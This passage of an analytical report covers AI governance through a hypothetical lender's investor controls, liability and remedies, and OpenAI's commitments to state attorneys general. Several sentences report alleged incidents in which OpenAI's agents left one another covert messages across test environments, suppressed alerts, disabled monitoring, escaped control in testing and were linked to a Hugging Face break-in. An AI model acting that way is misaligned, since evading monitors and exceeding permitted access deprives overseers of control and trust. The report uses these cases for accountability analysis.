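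However, the maximum fine is the same for both roles, and much of the law protecting borrowers applies to the lender regardless of who made the software. If a purchased system rejects people because of their ethnic origin, they can sue Lindley for discrimination. EU consumer credit rules that were due to apply from November 20, 2026 let an applicant ask the *creditor* to explain an automated credit assessment and to have a person review it. Lindley would need information from its vendor to give a useful explanation.

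Buying can also make a fault harder to find. Lindley's board delayed a launch because of a gap between districts that neither its testers nor the vendor could explain. An in-house team with access to the training data would have had a better chance of explaining it. A vendor's promise to cover Lindley's losses helps only up to the limit in the contract, which vendors often tie to the fees paid. If Lindley paid €300,000 a year and the limit was one year's fees, the vendor would cover 1% of a €30 million loss.

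Buying AI reduces compliance work more reliably than it reduces legal exposure. It reduces exposure only if the vendor is better at the job than Lindley and the contract lets Lindley check the vendor's work.

### Does central control raise the parent's exposure?

Lawyers sometimes advise a parent company to limit its involvement in its subsidiaries' operations. A shareholder normally isn't liable for a company's debts, but a parent that runs part of a subsidiary's business can become liable for the mistakes it makes in running it.

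In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent was not liable merely for owning a subsidiary, monitoring its performance and setting general policies, but could be liable if it operated the polluting factory itself. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), which villagers brought over pollution from a Zambian copper mine. It held that a parent may owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms if the parent takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant activity. Faulty group policies can be enough if the parent makes sure that subsidiaries follow them. A parent may also be liable if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and then doesn't. Irish courts aren't bound by English rulings but often find them persuasive.

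Lindley's parent would be close to that description. It sets the pass marks, employs the head of risk and has promised an investor that it will control which systems Ireland uses. If a pass mark were badly wrong, refused applicants could argue that the parent had harmed them directly. But many would have lost only money, and courts are more reluctant to impose a duty of care for financial loss than for harm from poisoned water.

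A parent company has to weigh the risk of being held liable against the harm that central control prevents. Suppose that a serious fault would cost €30 million, that the Irish subsidiary has only €8 million to pay with, and that central testing cuts the yearly chance of such a fault from 10% to 4%. A parent that keeps its distance loses at most its €8 million investment, so its expected loss is €0.8 million a year. If a fault occurs under central control, the parent loses €30 million if a court holds it liable and €8 million if not. Control still lowers the parent's expected loss as long as the chance of being held liable after a fault is below about 55%. It also cuts the total expected loss, including losses to applicants who would otherwise go unpaid, from €3 million to €1.2 million a year.

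With different figures, keeping its distance from the subsidiary could cost the parent less, so the lawyers' advice is defensible. But distance protects the parent less than it seems to. If regulators treat the group as one undertaking, they will look at whether the parent could decisively influence the subsidiary, and a parent that owns all the shares would have trouble denying that it could. Distance would also break the promise to the investor. The worst position is to publish a group AI policy and never enforce it, because the parent then risks liability without preventing any harm.

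Lindley would do best to buy a finished lending system from a vendor that accepts the provider's role, and to leave the vendor's name on it. The parent should set minimum pass marks and pay for the testing. The Irish directors should decide whether the system suits their customers, record their reasons, and keep the power to switch it off themselves. If Lindley later wants to adapt a general-purpose model, it should make the group technology company the provider from the start and staff it for the job, so that the Irish subsidiary doesn't become the provider just because someone wrote instructions for a chatbot.

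## Detecting a breach and enforcing the agreement

Lindley's veto, safety review and vendor contracts work only if somebody notices when staff ignore them. The lead investor works outside the company and won't see an unapproved lending system go live in Ireland.

The penalty needed to deter a breach also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose managers launch the system that the head of risk refused, to save the €6 million that waiting would cost. If there is a one-in-four chance that anyone notices, and Lindley keeps the money either way, the penalty must exceed €24 million for Lindley to expect a loss from the breach. If the chance is three in four, a penalty just above €8 million is enough. A court is unlikely to award €24 million for a breach that cost the investor very little, so the investor should negotiate for monitoring before penalties.

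### How the investor finds out

Lindley should keep a register of every AI system it uses, including those it considers harmless. Each entry should give the version, the supplier, the employee responsible, what the system decides or recommends, and who approved it. Staff may forget to register a tool or prefer not to, so testers should compare the register every quarter with supplier invoices and login records. Those records don't show AI features that a vendor adds to existing software free of charge, so someone also has to read vendors' update notices.

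Banks commonly make a borrower's officers certify each quarter that the company has kept the terms of its loan. Lindley's chief executive and the head of the Irish subsidiary could sign something similar for the investor. If the certificate states only that Lindley has met its AI commitments "to the best of our knowledge", an officer can sign it safely by not asking whether it has. A better certificate lists each lending system's version, its approval date, the number of applications it decided and any weekly tests that staff missed, because it is easier to prove that those details are false than to prove what an officer believed.

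An audit should start with customers' files, because the approved system's logs won't include decisions that another system made. Each quarter, the outside tester could pick 150 loan decisions at random and trace each one to the system version that made it. If 2% of decisions came from an unapproved version, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The investor needs these rights in its contract. Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records, but since 2025 the statute has mostly confined them to formal documents such as board minutes, which won't show which model refused an applicant. The contract should also set out how an audit works before a dispute arises. The protocols that OpenAI published for its embedded assessors cover scope, on-site access, disputes, interviews with staff and publication. Lindley should also copy their rules on conflict disclosures and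 cooling-off periods, because a tester who hopes for a consulting contract next year has a reason to be lenient.

Notice of incidents is harder to get right, because staff can see part of a problem without recognising it. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI employees noticed in May 2026 that AI agents from separate test environments were leaving one another messages, but didn't understand why it mattered. When the agents crashed the service that held the messages, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

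Lindley should therefore have to notify the investor of any unexplained event, even before anyone has decided whether it is a breach. Staff should copy the logs before they repair anything, and store the copies where an AI agent can't reach them. OpenAI discovered that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

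The contract must also define what counts as an incident. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting, which an investor could check if it had access to the full list.

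Employees will often know about a breach first. Irish law protects workers who report wrongdoing, including a failure to meet a legal obligation, but it is less clear that this protection covers reporting a broken promise to an investor. The shareholders' agreement should let employees report such a breach directly to the investor's named contacts and release them from their confidentiality duties to do so.

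### Comparing the remedies

Once the investor knows about a breach, its choice of remedy depends on what it can prove and how quickly it needs a result.

| Remedy | What the investor must prove | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Court order to stop using the system | A breach, and harm that money can't repair | Days or weeks |
| Damages | A breach, and the investor's own loss | A year or more |
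| Forced purchase of its shares | The event named in the contract | Months, if the buyer has the cash |
| Extra board seat | A trigger, as the outside tester determines | About a week |
| Withheld funding | Nothing, if Lindley must first show that it complied | The next payment date |

A court order is the best remedy for this harm because it stops the system. To get one before trial in Delaware, the investor must show that it will probably win, that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and that the order would do more good than harm. The second requirement is harder to meet when the harm falls on loan applicants rather than the investor. The parties can agree in the contract that any breach causes irreparable harm, and Delaware courts usually accept this, though they don't have to. The order would bind the parent, which would then have to use its control over the Irish subsidiary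 to stop the system.

Even a fast court takes days to rule, and the system decides 100 applications every business day. The agreement should therefore require Lindley to switch off a lending system as soon as the outside tester confirms that it lacks approval. Lindley would then have to argue for turning the system back on, and applicants would be protected from it in the meantime.

Damages are a poor substitute. Suppose an unapproved system wrongly refuses 30 good borrowers who would each have earned Lindley €500. Lindley loses €15,000, and the investor's 28% share of that loss is €4,200. If the system made money overall, the investor has lost nothing. The contract can set the damages in advance, but courts won't enforce a sum that is out of proportion to any loss the parties could have expected. The investor would also bear part of the payment, because its shares would lose about €280,000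 in value for every €1 million Lindley paid. The money would repair more harm if Lindley had to pay it to the applicants it had refused.

A forced share purchase lets the investor leave at an agreed price. But Delaware law restricts a company's power to buy back shares when it is short of funds. In *SV Investment Partners v. ThoughtWorks* (2010), investors who were owed about $67 million for their preferred shares could not collect most of it because the company didn't have the money. The founders could promise to buy the shares themselves, if they can afford to. However, the purchase would remove the one shareholder with a veto, so founders who wanted that outcome might decide that a breach was worth the price. An investor that wanted to sell would also have a reason to look for a breach.

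An extra board seat helps prevent future breaches but does little to remedy the current one. Withholding funding is the only remedy where delay hurts Lindley more than the investor.

### Releasing money in stages

Development banks have used staged funding for decades to control environmental and social harm. Before the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, invests in a company, it compares the company's practices with eight performance standards. An environmental and social action plan lists each gap, the fix and the deadline. The plan becomes part of the investment agreement, and the company may have to finish some actions before it receives any money.

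These plans work only if the bank is willing to stop paying. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, under an agreement that included such a plan and let the IFC withdraw support if the company broke it. The IFC's own watchdog later criticised its supervision of the project. Local farmers and fishers sued the IFC in Washington, and the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that the bank did not have absolute immunity. Lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at issue had not taken place mainly in the United States, which left the people the plan was meant to protect with no practical way to enforce it.

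No development bank appears to have published an action plan that limits how a borrower's AI systems make decisions. The IFC's standards date from 2012 and cover subjects such as labour, pollution and resettlement. The ban on discrimination in the labour standard could apply to an AI hiring tool, but no comparable ban covers a lender's decisions to refuse customers. IFC staff proposed a code of conduct for AI and similar technologies in 2020, but this is much weaker than a loan condition.

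Lindley and its investor could use the method anyway. If the investor puts in another €10 million, it could pay €4 million at signing, €3 million after six months and €3 million after twelve. Each later payment would require a complete officers' certificate, a clean sample from the outside tester and proof that Lindley had fixed earlier faults on time. The investor should place the full €10 million with an independent agent at signing, and the tester should decide whether Lindley has met the conditions. Otherwise, an investor that regretted the deal could invent a complaint and keep its money.

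Staged funding provides less leverage with each payment and none after month twelve. It could also backfire if Lindley ran short of cash and cut its testers first, which is another reason to keep the testers' budget in a separate account.

### When every party profits from the breach

All these remedies depend on the investor wanting to use them. If an unapproved lending system makes Lindley more valuable, the investor gains by keeping quiet, and so do the founders and managers. The loan applicants would object, but they don't know about the agreement and didn't sign it.

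One option is to let the applicants enforce the agreement. Delaware law allows outsiders to sue on a contract whose parties intended to benefit them, though most shareholders' agreements expressly rule this out. Lindley would reasonably fear thousands of claims, so it could limit each applicant's remedy to having an employee reconsider the application. This costs little per person but would still make a secret breach expensive if it affected many people.

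Lindley could also publish its promise. If its website falsely states that no AI system refuses loans until independent testers have approved the system, a consumer protection authority may be able to act against the misleading statement without being a party to the agreement. But companies may respond by promising less in public.

Private enforcement is even less dependable at the largest AI developers because the profits are so large. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. That is too sweeping if taken literally, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally delayed two models, but nobody has shown that those delays cost investors much.

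### OpenAI's public enforcers

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's promises without owning shares. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, Delaware obtained commitments that largely match those in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General.

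The California memorandum gives the state several ways to keep watch:

- **Public report (paragraph 17).** The public benefit corporation (PBC) must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- **Meetings (paragraph 18).** Senior PBC staff must be available every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations.
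- **Notice (paragraph 19).** The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker rights for its Class N shares or a move out of California.
- **Experts (paragraph 20).** The attorney general may hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete.

Under paragraph 24 of OpenAI's memorandum with the attorney general, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Paragraph 27 lets the memorandum end only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore can't end it alone, but a friendlier attorney general could agree to release the company.

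These terms protect OpenAI's structure better than they expose dangerous conduct. OpenAI must give three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Texas, but it doesn't have to give notice when a model escapes from a test environment. The state can ask about such events at the quarterly meetings, but that right evidently doesn't guarantee candid answers. In September 2026, the state opened an investigation into OpenAI and served a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

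California filed that complaint on November 16, 2026, against both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. It filed in the court named in paragraph 24, but the caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not the memorandum. That choice makes sense because the memorandum sets no penalties and does not define its central phrase, "safety and security". Under the state laws, California can ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits. It can also use OpenAI's public assurances about safeguards as evidence of deception.

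The fines alone would hardly matter. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled user instead. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has dealt constructively with the state.

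Other officials are acting without a memorandum. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under that state's consumer protection law and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. These actions weaken ProMarket's (2024) warning that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits, at least for a company as prominent as OpenAI. But the California suit came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a less famous company might never face one.

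### What watchdogs found after a year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments from the restructuring. It found OpenAI compliant on five and potentially noncompliant on three. It rated eight "presumed compliant", mostly because there was no public evidence of noncompliance, so the ratings depend on what OpenAI publishes as well as what it does. For example, nothing is public about how often the meetings under paragraph 18 take place.

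OpenAI has since met its obligation to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which another group of critics published around the first anniversary, calls this the bare minimum and describes the SSC as existing "on paper". The description seems unfair because the committee has delayed models, but the complaint about its lack of staff is stronger.

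Another critic, the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, told Fortune (2026) that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The memorandum partly addresses this concern, since several of its paragraphs mention safety and the state can enforce them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a separate watchdog, the Midas Project, accuses OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

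OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by early December 2026, more than a month after the anniversary of the restructuring. Paragraph 17 sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. A good report would list the SSC's decisions, its staff and the incidents it heard about. But Paragraph 17 requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, and a promotional account of charitable grants might meet that requirement.

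### How controls lapse

An investor can lose a control by not enforcing it. If the investor learns of three unapproved updates and does nothing, Lindley can argue that the investor has waived its right to object. Contracts usually provide that silence is not a waiver, but Delaware courts can find that the parties' conduct waived that clause too. The investor should object in writing within days, even if it decides to let an update stand. Any waiver it grants should cover one version and expire on a fixed date.

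Amendments can weaken the investor's veto just as quietly. Founders who could never persuade the investor to give up its veto might persuade it to raise the limit on changed decisions from 2% to 5%, and later to 10%. The investor should test past updates against the proposed limit to see how many would have escaped review.

The clause applies to companies that use Lindley's lending systems only while Lindley controls them. If the parent sold most of the Irish subsidiary to another lender, the veto would end there the same day. The agreement could bar such a sale unless the buyer accepted the veto, but buyers would then offer less.

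A listing raises the same problem at OpenAI, which filed confidentially for one in June 2026. Economic Security Project describes a coalition's request that California review OpenAI's compliance with the memorandum as a listing approaches. Not For Private Gain calls for confirmation that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive. The memorandum protects the Foundation's control only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and it lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up.

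A claim can also fail because it is brought too late. Someone who challenges a veto's validity may have only three years from signing, as in the Moelis case. An investor suing over a breach of contract normally has three years in Delaware and six in Ireland. In Delaware the period usually runs from the breach, even if the investor hasn't discovered it, but a contract involving at least $100,000 can extend the period to as long as 20 years. An investor that wants an urgent order must act much sooner, because waiting several months suggests that the matter isn't urgent.

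### A year at Lindley

The calendar starts when the parties sign. Weekly tests continue throughout.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The head of risk completes the register, and Lindley pays the year's testing budget into its separate account |
| 2 | Staff practise switching back to the last approved system |
| 3 | Officers sign the first certificate, and the outside tester samples 150 decisions |
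| 4 | The risk committee meets credit officers without their managers |
| 5 | The investor reviews every waiver and emergency change |
| 6 | Second certificate and sample; the agent releases €3 million if both are clean |
| 7 | Testers compare the vendor's version records with Lindley's |
| 8 | Staff rehearse an incident and time how long the investor's notice takes |
| 9 | Third certificate and sample |
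| 10 | The parties update the Test Set and check whether the investor still holds 10% |
| 11 | Lawyers list expiring contracts and the deadline for suing over each known breach |
| 12 | Fourth certificate and sample; the agent releases the last €3 million if both are clean, and the risk committee names next year's tester |

Lindley could follow this calendar and still have a control that doesn't work in practice. Warning signs include certificates with identical wording every quarter (especially if the systems have changed), a register to which nobody has ever added a forgotten tool, and a testing account that still holds most of its money in month eleven. The investor should also call its two named contacts to check that they are still there, since a reminder sent to someone who has left still counts under the veto clause.

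A year without a refusal is harder to interpret, because Lindley may have bought good systems. To check whether the review catches flawed ones, the risk committee could ask the outside tester to alter a copy of the approved system so that it refuses 10% of borrowers who repaid, twice the limit, and send the copy through the normal review without warning the head of risk. If the review approves the altered copy, the committee should stop new launches and retest every system approved that year.
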